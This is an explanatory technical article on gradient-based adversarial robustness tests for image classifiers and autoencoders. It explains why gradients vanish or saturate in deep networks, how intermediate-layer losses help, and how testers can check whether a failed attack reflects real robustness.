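# Intermediate-layer losses for adversarial attacks when gradients vanish in deep networks

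## Gradient-based robustness tests and the parts of an encoder

A gradient-based robustness test measures how much a small, deliberately chosen change to an input can damage a neural network's output. The tester keeps the trained weights fixed, chooses a loss that measures the damage, and computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the input, which is how fast the loss rises as each pixel changes. Following the gradient to increase the loss should lead to a very damaging change. Researchers run these tests on image classifiers, which assign labels; autoencoders, which compress an image and then rebuild it; and the vision encoders that feed images into larger models.

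A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable, because the tester can show the image that breaks it. A failed attack may mean that no damaging change of the permitted size exists, or that one exists and the search missed it. The final score is the same in both cases, although the model is robust only in the first.

The second explanation is worth taking seriously for deep networks, because the gradient must pass backwards from the output through every layer and can shrink or lose accuracy before it reaches the pixels. An intermediate-layer loss can sometimes help. It measures damage to the activations of an earlier layer (the numbers that layer computes), so the gradient has fewer layers to cross.

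### What the attacker may do

An adversarial perturbation is a change $\rho$ that an attacker adds to an input $x$ and optimizes to make the network produce a wrong output. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes the rules of a robustness test, called its threat model, in terms of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal can be one particular wrong output (a targeted attack) or any wrong output (an untargeted one).

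The main limit on an attacker's capability is the perturbation budget $c$, the largest change the attacker may make. A damage figure means little unless the budget is also given. Under the usual L-infinity bound, each pixel may change by at most $c$, and all pixels may change at once. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) mostly used a budget of 0.031 for pixel values between 0 and 1, or about 8 of 256 brightness levels. Budgets for autoencoders vary much more. *GRILL* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues, 2025), a paper on stronger attacks against autoencoders, used grid search to choose budgets of 0.035 to 0.05 for one model and 0.21 to 0.30 for another.

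A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. Serious robustness tests normally assume this access, because a model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands one who knows less, while the reverse does not hold. Intermediate-layer losses require white-box access because they are computed from hidden activations.

Put together, the test asks for

$$\max_{\|\rho\|_\infty \le c} L(x+\rho).$$

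Carlini and colleagues note that computing this maximum exactly is usually intractable. An attack returns the loss at the best point it found, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The resulting robustness score is therefore an upper bound on the model's real robustness, and it may be a loose one. Researchers use gradients because random guessing makes this bound very loose. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

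Most attacks are sample-specific, meaning the attacker runs a separate optimization for each image. A universal perturbation is a single $\rho$ that has to work on many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define it as a perturbation whose norm stays below a limit and which changes the predicted label with at least a chosen probability over the distribution of images. They computed such perturbations from 10,000 training images, with a norm limit of 10 on pixel values that run to about 250. Adding them to 50,000 images not used in the optimization changed the labels of 78% to 94% of those images, depending on which of six classifiers they attacked. Under the same norm limit, the best sample-specific perturbation for an image does at least as much damage as the best universal one, because the sample-specific search could have chosen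 the universal $\rho$. If a sample-specific attack is weaker on the same images, its optimizer has failed to find the best perturbation.

### How the search moves

The basic procedure is projected gradient ascent. From the current input $x^t$, the attacker takes a step of size $\eta$ up the gradient and then projects the result back into the permitted region:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \eta\,\nabla_x L(x^t)\right).$$

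For an L-infinity budget, the projection $\Pi$ clips each pixel to within $c$ of its original value. Attacks also clip pixels to the valid brightness range.

The common variant keeps only the sign of each gradient entry:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\right).$$

The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) use a linear model to motivate taking the sign of the gradient. If the output is $w^\top x$ and each pixel can change by at most $c$, the best perturbation sets $\rho_i = c\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$ and raises the output by $c$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Even a pixel with a small weight should change by the full $c$, since changing it less would not allow any other pixel to change more. Taking a single sign step of size $c$ gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Taking many smaller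 steps, with clipping in between, gives projected gradient descent (PGD), which increases the loss despite its name. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

Much of the confidence in PGD comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, even though the end points lay far apart. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss with respect to the input would find much better maxima. The evidence came from classifiers for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, so it is weak evidence about deep autoencoders. The conjecture also assumes a fixed loss. A different loss on the same network produces different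 gradients, which may lead an attack to a better maximum.

Attackers can also swap the plain step for a more elaborate optimizer; *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019) lists momentum, RMSprop and Adam as options. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced for training networks, keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, separately for each coordinate. After correcting both for their start at zero (the hats below), an attacker moves the input by

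$$\alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

and clips as before. If the gradient shrinks by a factor of 1,000 everywhere, numerator and denominator shrink together and the step stays the same, as long as $\epsilon$ is negligible. The default is $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. For a constant gradient entry of $10^{-4}$ the step is practically full size, at $10^{-8}$ it is half size, and at $10^{-10}$ about 1% of it is left.

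So a small gradient alone does not stop a sign attack, and it stops Adam only when it is extremely small. Both methods need a correct direction. If a gradient entry is only rounding error, the sign step still makes a full-size move, quite possibly in the wrong direction, and if the entry is exactly zero, it makes no move. "Vanishing gradient" is therefore best defined as any gradient that is too small or too inaccurate at the input to guide the attack.

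A search can also fail because its step size is too small. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues run Adam with $\alpha = 10^{-4}$ on four of their five autoencoders. Each step changes a pixel by at most roughly $\alpha$, so using the full budget of 0.05 takes about 500 steps in the same direction. An attack that stops after 100 steps would look weak even if its gradients were good.

### Encoder, latent code and decoder

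An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder $\phi$ maps an image with $d$ pixel values to a shorter list of $n$ numbers, the latent code, and the decoder $\psi$ maps the code back to an image. The whole model is $\mathcal{Y}(x) = \psi(\phi(x))$. In a variational autoencoder (VAE) the encoder produces the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and the decoder works from a random sample of it. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues test their attacks on five autoencoders:

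- β-VAE puts extra weight on the penalty that keeps the code distribution close to a standard one, which encourages each coordinate to capture a separate feature.
- TC-VAE pursues the same separation by penalizing statistical dependence between the coordinates.
- NVAE has a hierarchy of latent codes for different scales of the image.
- DiffAE rebuilds the image with a diffusion model, which removes noise step by step.
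- MAE, the masked autoencoder, learns by reconstructing images from which training has hidden random patches.

There is no label to flip in an autoencoder, and Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, point out that this leaves no sharp criterion for success. For an untargeted test the usual answer is to fix the budget and measure how far the reconstruction moves. With $x_a$ for the perturbed input and $\Delta$ for a distance (often the ordinary Euclidean one), the output attack maximizes the output deviation

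$$\delta^* = \Delta(\mathcal{Y}(x_a), \mathcal{Y}(x)),$$

and the latent attack maximizes the deviation of the code,

$$\Delta(\phi(x_a), \phi(x)).$$

At the clean image, both deviations are zero and a squared distance has zero gradient, so the search has to start from a slightly noisy copy.

The latent attack is already an intermediate-layer loss. In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) wanted to alter an image slightly so that its reconstruction would show a completely different target image. Optimizing the output directly only blurred the reconstruction, so they matched the target's latent code instead. This produced recognizable targets, although the input distortion grew roughly in proportion to the effect on the reconstruction.

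Neither the latent attack nor the output attack is stronger on every model. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues ran targeted versions of both on the same models and scored resistance on a scale where values near 100 mean the attack achieved almost nothing. For a simple VAE, the scores were close, at 25 for the latent attack and 27 for the output attack. For two versions of DRAW, a recurrent autoencoder that builds its image over 16 steps, the scores were 75 and 95 for the latent attack, and 26 and 47 for the output attack. A tester who used only the latent attack would have judged the second version almost unbreakable. The sample was small (20 image pairs per dataset), but a gap of 48 points on identical weights is hard to attribute to noise. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) nevertheless calls the latent attack the best performing in the literature at the time.

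Each objective has a weakness. The output attack measures the damage that matters, but its gradient has to pass through both the decoder and the encoder. The latent attack skips the decoder, but may use its perturbation budget on changes to the latent code that don't affect the decoder's output. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues use a product loss, which multiplies the two deviations, to get some of the benefit of both.

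### Jacobians, singular values and the condition number

The Jacobian of a layer or network is the table of its slopes: the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. For a small enough change, multiplying the change by the Jacobian predicts the effect on the output. When one map follows another, the slopes multiply, and the chain rule becomes a matrix product, $J_{\mathcal{Y}} = J_\psi J_\phi$. Take a toy autoencoder with two pixels and a code of two numbers:

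$$J_\phi = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.001 \end{pmatrix}, \quad J_\psi = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 100 \end{pmatrix}, \quad J_\psi J_\phi = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks its principal directions. In these diagonal matrices they are the diagonal entries, so the encoder doubles changes to the first pixel and shrinks changes to the second a thousandfold. The condition number $\kappa$ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. It is 2,000 for the encoder, 100 for the decoder and 20 for the two together. A matrix with a very large $\kappa$ is ill-conditioned. If some direction has no effect, $\kappa$ is infinite by convention. This is normal for an encoder whose code is shorter than its input, since at least $d-n$ independent directions in pixel space leave the code unchanged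 to first order.

Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transposes of the same matrices, in reverse order. Suppose the loss has slope 1 in both output pixels. The gradient is then $(1, 100)$ at the latent code, where the large second coordinate reflects the decoder's sensitivity in that direction. At the input it is $(2, 0.1)$, so a plain gradient step moves the second pixel a twentieth as far as the first. The encoder therefore masks the direction in which the decoder is most sensitive. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues see this masking as both an obstacle and an opportunity.

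If the toy network were linear, though, the small gradient would be accurate. Moving the second pixel by 0.05 would change the output by 0.005, whatever loss the attacker used. The masking matters to an attacker only because real networks are nonlinear and a Jacobian describes them at a single point. If the encoder's 0.001 rises to 1 a short way from $x$, still within the budget, the output's slope with respect to the second pixel rises to 100 there, and a search guided by the slope at $x$ may never reach that region. A near-zero singular value at $x$ can therefore occur both when the network is robust around $x$ and when its output changes sharply nearby.

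### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues coined the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where a defense's design leaves an attacker without useful gradients. The gradients may be missing or wrong, depend on randomness at test time, or vanish or explode in a very deep computation. Of nine defenses at the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, seven relied on this effect. New attacks broke six of them completely and one partially, under the threat models of the original papers. Such defenses inflate robustness scores because every failed attack counts as robustness, even when damaging perturbations still exist. Researchers respond with adaptive attacks, which they optimize against the model and its defense together. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) builds such attacks for thirteen further defenses to check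 their original evaluations. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues suspect that ill-conditioned autoencoders can block attacks in a similar way even without a defense.

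## Why gradients shrink on the way back to the input

Whether an autoencoder can hide its weaknesses in this way depends on what each layer does to the gradient. Write the network as $n$ layers, with $h_k$ for the activations of layer $k$ and $J_k$ for that layer's Jacobian at the current input. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L = J_1^\top J_2^\top \cdots J_n^\top\,\nabla_{h_n} L.$$

If every layer halves the length of the gradient, about 0.001 of it remains after 10 layers and 0.000001 after 20. The gradient of a loss on the activations of layer $k$ passes back through only the first $k$ layers, so it is halved $k$ times.

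In an ordinary layer, $J_k = D_k W_k$, where $W_k$ holds the weights and $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of each unit's activation function. The sigmoid, $S(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, has a slope of at most 0.25, so a sigmoid layer shrinks the gradient unless its weights stretch it at least fourfold. The ReLU function passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so its slope is 1 or 0.

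Gradient decay alone does not show that an attack has missed something. If ten linear layers each halve the length of every vector, they shrink both the gradient and the effect of any perturbation on the output about a thousandfold.

When the loss is the squared output deviation, the overall gain enters the gradient twice. Near the clean image, the gradient is $2J^\top J\rho$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the whole network and $\rho$ is the perturbation. With a gain of 0.001 and a perturbation of length 0.01, the gradient has a length of only $2 \times 10^{-8}$. Using the plain distance instead of its square removes one of the two factors of the gain and raises the gradient's length to 0.001.

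### Saturated units and saturated losses

A single layer can also shrink the gradient sharply. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at an input of 0 and about 0.000045 at an input of 10, a drop equivalent to more than twelve halvings. At 10 the unit is saturated, so its input can change a good deal while its output barely moves. Unlike the linear layers above, it may still respond strongly if a larger perturbation moves its input back to the steep part of the curve.

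Losses saturate too. Classifiers compute a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i$. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write its gradient as

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i.$$

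When the network is very confident, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every coefficient in this formula is close to 0. With two classes, both coefficients have size $1/(1+e^m)$, where $m$ is the true logit minus the other logit.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the computed $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17, so the true-class term becomes exactly zero. The rival's probability is stored directly as a small number, which 32-bit arithmetic can represent up to a margin of roughly 87 to 104, depending on how the hardware treats the very smallest numbers. Between those margins, the gradient at the logits is nonzero but wrong, because the true-class term is missing. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the true logit at a rate of 3 and the rival logit at a rate of 1. The correct gradient is proportional to $1-3=-2$, so the attacker should darken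 the pixel. The truncated gradient is proportional to $+1$, so a sign attack brightens the pixel by a full step. A classifier with a single logit and a sigmoid has no separate rival term, so for an image whose true label is 1, the gradient at the logit is exactly zero above a margin of about 17.

Dividing all logits by a constant can restore vanished gradients without changing any decision. Croce and Hein tried this on a CIFAR-10 classifier from Atzmon and colleagues. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective; with smaller logits, the same attack gave a much more accurate assessment of robustness. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that PGD on the plain cross-entropy left a defense called neural level sets with 79.12% accuracy, while PGD on rescaled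 logits left it with 40.12%. A loss built from a difference of logits, with no exponentials, lowered accuracy to 40.07% without rescaling.

That case is an outlier. On the 14 other CIFAR-10 defenses that Yu and colleagues tested under the same L-infinity budget, rescaling lowered accuracy by 0.64 to 3.19 points. Some of that smaller drop may be unrelated to rounding, since rescaling also changes how much weight the loss gives each rival class.

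Scaling the logits down keeps the softmax from saturating, but scaling them down too far shrinks the whole gradient in proportion. For two classes, the gradient is largest when the rescaled margin is about 1.28. Yu and colleagues recompute the best scale factor at every step because the logits change during the attack.

Hidden layers can saturate just as completely. In *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) deliberately trained a small network to saturate and found that more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero.

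### Vanishing gradients in training

The term "vanishing gradient" comes from research on training, where the gradient with respect to the weights passes through the same layers as the input gradient. Bengio and colleagues described the problem in 1994 for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step. Glorot and Bengio later showed analytically that deep feedforward networks also have it, according to *On the biological plausibility of orthogonal initialisation for solving gradient instability* (2022).

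The classical sufficient condition for vanishing gradients, given in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012), is that the weight matrix's largest eigenvalue is below $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is an upper bound on the slope of the activation function. *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) uses the largest singular value instead, which is safer because it guarantees that the gradient shrinks in every direction at every step. For the sigmoid, whose slope is at most $1/4$, the limit is 4.

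Eigenvalues can mislead badly once the layers differ. Both of these matrices have only zero eigenvalues, but their product multiplies one direction by 100:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&10\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\10&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

*Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) later studied all the singular values together, in wide networks with random weights. If $\chi$ is the mean squared singular value of one layer's Jacobian, the mean for a network of $L$ layers is $\chi^L$. Gradients typically vanish when $\chi$ is below 1 and explode when it is above 1. Halving the gradient's length at each layer corresponds to $\chi = 0.25$.

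Setting $\chi$ to 1 preserves the length of a random vector only on average. In a deep linear network with normally distributed random weights, the largest squared singular value grows roughly as $2.7L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. At 100 layers, the largest singular value is about 16 while the mean squared singular value is 1, so many others must be small. Dynamical isometry is the stronger property that all singular values of the network's Jacobian stay close to 1, so every vector roughly keeps its length. Pennington and colleagues show that ReLU networks of this kind can't have this property, while sigmoidal ones can if their weight matrices start out orthogonal (rotations or reflections, up to scale). In their experiments, deep networks with the property learned orders of magnitude faster than those without it. *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal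 Way* (2018) shows that residual networks, where each layer adds its result to its own input, can have the property with any activation function.

These results describe networks at the start of training, but an attacker faces trained weights. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, hypothesize that approximate isometry survives training. So the theory suggests which designs pass gradients well, but a tester would still have to measure the gradients in any particular autoencoder.

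### Testing the ill-conditioning argument

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues make a claim about the other end of the spectrum. They argue that a single layer whose smallest singular value is near zero could make the whole input gradient insignificant. For a layer that loses no direction on the way back, the general bound is

$$\sigma_{\min}\|g\| \le \|J^\top g\| \le \sigma_{\max}\|g\|.$$

A layer's smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}$, gives only the worst-case shrinkage of a gradient passing back through it. If a layer has two singular values, 10 and 0.000001, and vectors of length 1 are sent back through it in random directions, about 94% come out with a length of at least 1 and fewer than 1% with a length below 0.1. Only vectors that point almost exactly along the weak direction vanish. In a layer with hundreds of directions, one near-zero singular value matters even less to a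 typical vector. For the gradient to vanish, most of it has to lie in weak directions, at one layer or cumulatively over several. This may happen in trained networks, but a small $\sigma_{\min}$ doesn't show that it does.

The compression in an autoencoder is less of an obstacle to gradients than it looks. Some pixel changes leave the code unchanged, but this affects only the forward pass. On the backward pass, the encoder's transposed Jacobian maps the gradient at the code to a gradient at the pixels. Because the code has fewer dimensions than the input, a nonzero gradient at the code stays nonzero at the pixels if the Jacobian has full rank. The decoder does discard some output directions on the backward pass, but for small perturbations, the output deviation consists entirely of changes the decoder produced, and none of those lie in the discarded directions.

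A linear network gives a cleaner test, because there the whole search has a known outcome. Let the network be $\mathcal{Y}(x)=Ax$, with $A$ as ill-conditioned as one likes. The squared output deviation is $\|A\rho\|^2$ and its gradient is $2A^\top A\rho$. Suppose the budget limits the Euclidean length of $\rho$ to $c$, and the attacker takes very large steps and rescales after each one. The update becomes

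$$\rho \leftarrow c\,\frac{A^\top A\rho}{\|A^\top A\rho\|}.$$

This is power iteration, a standard method for finding the direction that a matrix stretches most. Each step multiplies the component of $\rho$ along every singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the strongest direction soon dominates. Suppose the singular values are 10 and $10^{-6}$, and the starting noise has only a thousandth of its length in the strong direction. After one step and before rescaling, the strong component is 0.1 and the weak one is $10^{-12}$. The ill-conditioning therefore speeds up the attack, which finds the worst perturbation almost immediately.

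Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that this equivalence holds for ReLU networks as long as every perturbation within the budget stays in a region where the network is linear. They also found that perturbations against their trained CIFAR-10 classifiers aligned strongly with the dominant singular vectors. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) used the same kind of direction in hidden layers in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* to build universal perturbations from 64 images. These perturbations fooled classifiers on more than 60% of 50,000 images.

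The guarantee does not carry over to a limit on each pixel. Finding the L-infinity perturbation with the largest Euclidean effect is NP-hard even for a linear network, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Sign steps can get stuck in a small example:

$$A^\top A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Starting near $(0.1c, -0.1c)$, they go to the corner $(c,-c)$ and stay there, with a squared deviation of $2c^2$, while the corner $(c,c)$ gives $6c^2$. The condition number of $A$ is about 1.7, close to ideal, so ill-conditioning can't be the cause. Restarting from other random points is enough to find the better corner.

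Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues cite Gupta and Ajanthan's work on binary networks, whose weights are all $-1$ or $1$, as a case where ill-conditioned Jacobians made networks seem more robust than they were. The results of that work point more towards a saturated loss. Gupta and Ajanthan split the input gradient into the network's Jacobian and an error signal, the slope of the loss at the logits. They then multiply all logits by one positive number, which scales every singular value of the Jacobian equally and so can't change its condition number. This scaling still cut the accuracy of a binary-weight ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD from 26.98% to zero.

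Their measurements on 500 correctly classified images fit this reading. The binary-weight network had a mean singular value of 35.3, against 8.09 for its ordinary counterpart, and the average gradient length was nearly the same (0.227 against 0.242). But the binary network's gradients had more entries that were exactly zero. The length of a gradient's sign vector is the square root of the number of nonzero entries, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image when no entry is zero. This length averaged 55 for the ordinary network and 44 for the binary one. An average of 44 could mean that about a fifth of the images gave no gradient at all, which the average gradient length would not show.

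A second network, with binary weights and activations, fits this explanation less well. Its sign vectors had almost no zeros, but rescaling still cut its accuracy under PGD from 8.57% to 0.03%. Rounding errors or the changed weighting of rival classes may explain this drop.

The formal argument for ill-conditioning also has a gap. *ALMA*, a paper by Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues on a closely related attack, includes a lemma about decoders whose smallest singular value tends to zero. It states that the perturbation that maximizes a product loss damages the output at least as much as the one that maximizes the output deviation itself. But by definition, no permitted perturbation can cause a larger output deviation than the true maximizer. The product loss can have a strict advantage only if the lemma is about the points an optimizer actually reaches, which depend on the shape of the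 loss away from the clean image.

### Flat regions beside steep ones

What the ill-conditioning argument needs, then, is nonlinearity. Suppose the loss depends on the change $\rho$ to one pixel as

$$L(\rho) = -0.1\rho + S(1000(\rho-0.03)),$$

where $S$ is the sigmoid and the budget is 0.05. At $\rho=0$ the sigmoid is saturated and contributes a slope of about 0.0000000001. The total slope is therefore $-0.1$, and the attack moves the pixel to $-0.05$, which raises the loss by 0.005. Moving it to $+0.05$ would have raised the loss by 0.995.

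The gradient in this example is accurate and not small, but at the starting point it leads away from the damaging inputs, so neither sign steps nor Adam would help. Inside the network, the gradient through the saturated unit shrank so much that the gradient through a slightly less flat path outweighed it. A loss on the sigmoid's input would have a slope of 1,000 in the right direction. A large enough random start might also reach the steep part, but the odds get worse with many pixels and many such units.

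Real networks get steeper close to their data. Roth and colleagues tracked the largest singular value of the Jacobian while moving away from test images. It grew large nearby in normally trained classifiers but stayed low in adversarially trained ones, which had seen attacked images during training. This supports the general picture, but tracking the largest singular value does not show whether near-zero ones become large within the attack budget, as the argument about autoencoders requires.

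### When the size of the gradient matters

Uniform shrinkage hardly affects sign steps or Adam, because both cancel out a common scale factor. If 20 layers only multiplied every gradient entry by 0.000001, a sign attack would take exactly the same steps as before and Adam would take nearly the same ones, while plain gradient ascent with a fixed step size would barely move.

A shrinking gradient can round to exactly zero, and how soon this happens depends on the number format. A gradient that starts at 1 and halves at each layer reaches zero after about 150 layers in 32-bit arithmetic, but after only 25 in the common 16-bit format. Running a deep model in half precision to save memory can therefore zero out a gradient that would have stayed nonzero in full precision.

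Averaging the squared error over an image's pixels, instead of summing it, can also push the gradient below Adam's small constant $\epsilon$. For a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, averaging divides the gradient by 12,288. A gradient entry of $10^{-6}$ then falls to about $10^{-10}$, and Adam takes less than 1% of its normal step.

Unlike sign steps, Adam's steps depend on past gradients, so they are insensitive to gradient scale only if the scaling factor stays constant during the attack. With Adam's default settings, the running average $v$ loses 0.1% of its old value per step. If the perturbation enters a flat region and the gradient suddenly drops a thousandfold, $v$ still reflects the earlier, larger gradients. The steps shrink to roughly a thousandth of their normal size, and recovering most of that size takes about 14,000 more iterations.

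Rounding error is a separate problem from small gradients, because 32-bit floating-point numbers keep about seven significant digits however small they are. Multiplication alone adds little relative error, but the error can be large when large terms nearly cancel. If the terms in a gradient entry are as large as 1 and their true sum is 0.00000001, rounding errors can exceed the sum and make its computed sign unreliable. Computing the output deviation also involves subtracting nearly equal numbers. With an overall gain of 0.000001 and starting noise of 0.001, the clean and perturbed outputs differ by about a billionth. If the outputs are close to 1, they will usually round to the same numbers, which makes the deviation and its gradient exactly zero.

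Gradient size also matters in universal attacks. The GRILL algorithm from Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues sums deviations over a batch of images and passes the gradient of the resulting loss to Adam. Suppose that, for one pixel, 10 images each contribute $+1$ to such a gradient and 90 images with vanishing gradients each contribute $-0.000001$. The total is almost 10, so the pixel moves in the direction that suits the 10 images. Adam rescales the total but can't restore the influence of the other 90. This follows from the update rule, but how often it happens in practice is an open question. A tester could check by rescaling each image's gradient to the same length before adding them.

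Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues offer gradient histograms as evidence that GRILL recovers the gradient signal. For NVAE and DiffAE, the baseline attacks' gradients stay sharply concentrated near zero, while GRILL's are larger and more spread out. The larger values alone are weak evidence, because GRILL multiplies the output deviation by the layer deviations, which can enlarge the gradients, and Adam cancels most of any constant factor. GRILL's histograms also have lower kurtosis, meaning relatively fewer extreme values, and a constant factor can't produce that difference. This is better evidence that something other than scale has changed, but it doesn't show whether the new gradient direction is better.

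### Weight spectra and Jacobian spectra

Most of the published evidence of ill-conditioning in autoencoders concerns the weight matrices $W_k$ alone. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues describe their models as mildly or severely ill-conditioned based on the singular values of individual layers' weights. But the gradient passes through $D_kW_k$, which also depends on the slopes of the units and therefore on the image.

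A layer's weight matrix can make its Jacobian look better or worse than it is. An identity weight matrix has a condition number of 1, but if one of the layer's sigmoid units receives an input of 0 and another receives 10, the condition number of the Jacobian is about 5,500. Conversely, a linear residual layer computes $x + Wx$, so its Jacobian is $I + W$. If every singular value of $W$ is 0.000001, $W$ is close to zero, but the gradient passes through the added copy of the input almost unchanged.

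Roth and colleagues found that penalizing the largest singular values of the weight matrices during training hardly changed the singular values of the network's Jacobian compared with standard training. Penalizing the Jacobian's largest singular value reduced those values substantially. Measuring the Jacobian directly was feasible, at least for a classifier of that size. They extracted the full matrix, up to the last hidden layer, for 200 test images and their perturbed versions, and computed every singular value.

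## How to tell a vanished gradient from a robust model

A tester can usually find out why an attack failed with a few measurements, most of which need only a few images. Some failures have nothing to do with gradients and are worth ruling out first. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-examined published evaluations. One ensemble defense's accuracy under PGD fell from 48% to zero when the attack ran for 100 steps instead of 10. They also found that the PGD code in four popular attack libraries returned the last image of the search, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. An attack should therefore keep the best point it visits and run until the loss levels off. Pintor and colleagues treat a search as unfinished if the last 10 steps brought 1% or more of its total improvement.

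### Measuring the gradient

The measurements should start from a random point within the budget, because the squared output deviation has zero gradient at the clean image. The unsquared distance has an undefined gradient there, and software may return zero or an error value. Drawing each pixel's change uniformly between $-c$ and $c$ usually avoids these gradient problems, as well as the rounding problems that very small starting noise can cause. For a variational autoencoder, the clean and perturbed outputs should use the same random draw for the latent code, or the deviation may mostly measure sampling noise.

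The tester then backpropagates the loss and records, for each image and at every layer, the length of the gradient and the fraction of its entries that are exactly zero. Averaging over images can hide those with no gradient at all. If the gradient is already zero at the output, the loss has saturated. If it is nonzero at the output but drops sharply at one hidden layer, that layer's units are probably saturated. If it shrinks steadily through all the layers, its direction may still be intact, in which case a sign attack will work as usual.

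Zero gradients in a hidden ReLU layer are normal, because inactive units block the gradient. Zero gradients at the pixels are more suspicious, and if every pixel of an image has one, a gradient attack can't move. The gradient's length at a hidden layer depends partly on the scale of that layer's activations. Making the activations 1,000 times larger and the next layer's weights 1,000 times smaller leaves the network's function unchanged, but makes the gradient at that layer 1,000 times shorter. So a gradient that shrinks at one layer and recovers closer to the input is harmless, unless some of its entries round to zero before it recovers.

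Repeating the measurement in 64-bit arithmetic shows whether rounding has corrupted the gradient. For example, the true slope of a sigmoid unit at an input of 20 is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, but software that computes it as $S(1-S)$ in 32-bit arithmetic gets exactly zero, because $S$ rounds to 1. 64-bit arithmetic gives the correct slope at 20 but also gives zero at 40, so it extends the usable range without removing the limit. The whole computation has to run in 64 bits, including the weights and the input. If many entries of the gradient then change sign, rounding has corrupted the 32-bit gradient. If the two gradients agree and are nonzero, the gradient is probably accurate at that point, and the model is either robust or flat there with steeper regions nearby.

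*AERIAL* (2026) makes a similar comparison between 8-bit and 32-bit versions of networks that decode brain recordings. For one network, the gradients of the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. Perturbations optimized on the 32-bit version reduced the 8-bit version's accuracy to 22.7%, compared with 22.5% for perturbations optimized on the 8-bit version itself. The 32-bit gradients did not make the attack stronger, so low precision had not masked useful gradient information.

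### Results the attack has to beat

An accurate but small gradient fits both explanations, so the remaining checks compare the attack's result with misclassifications that are known to be possible. One check is to raise the budget until a working attack must succeed. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier then gives every image the same label, so with ten equally common classes its worst-case accuracy is at most 10%. A budget of 1 lets the attacker replace the image with any other, so the worst-case accuracy is zero for any classifier that uses more than one label. If the measured accuracy stays above these limits, the attack has missed adversarial examples that exist.

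Autoencoders have no label to flip, but other images can provide a similar test. For a second image $x'$ from the dataset, let

$$x_a = x + \mathrm{clip}(x' - x, -c, c).$$

This moves every pixel of $x$ towards $x'$ as far as the budget allows. The tester computes the output deviation for many choices of $x'$, using one forward pass for each, and keeps the largest value. A gradient attack that can't beat this value is not finding the worst perturbation. Unlike the test with a grey image, this one also works at the small budgets the tester cares about.

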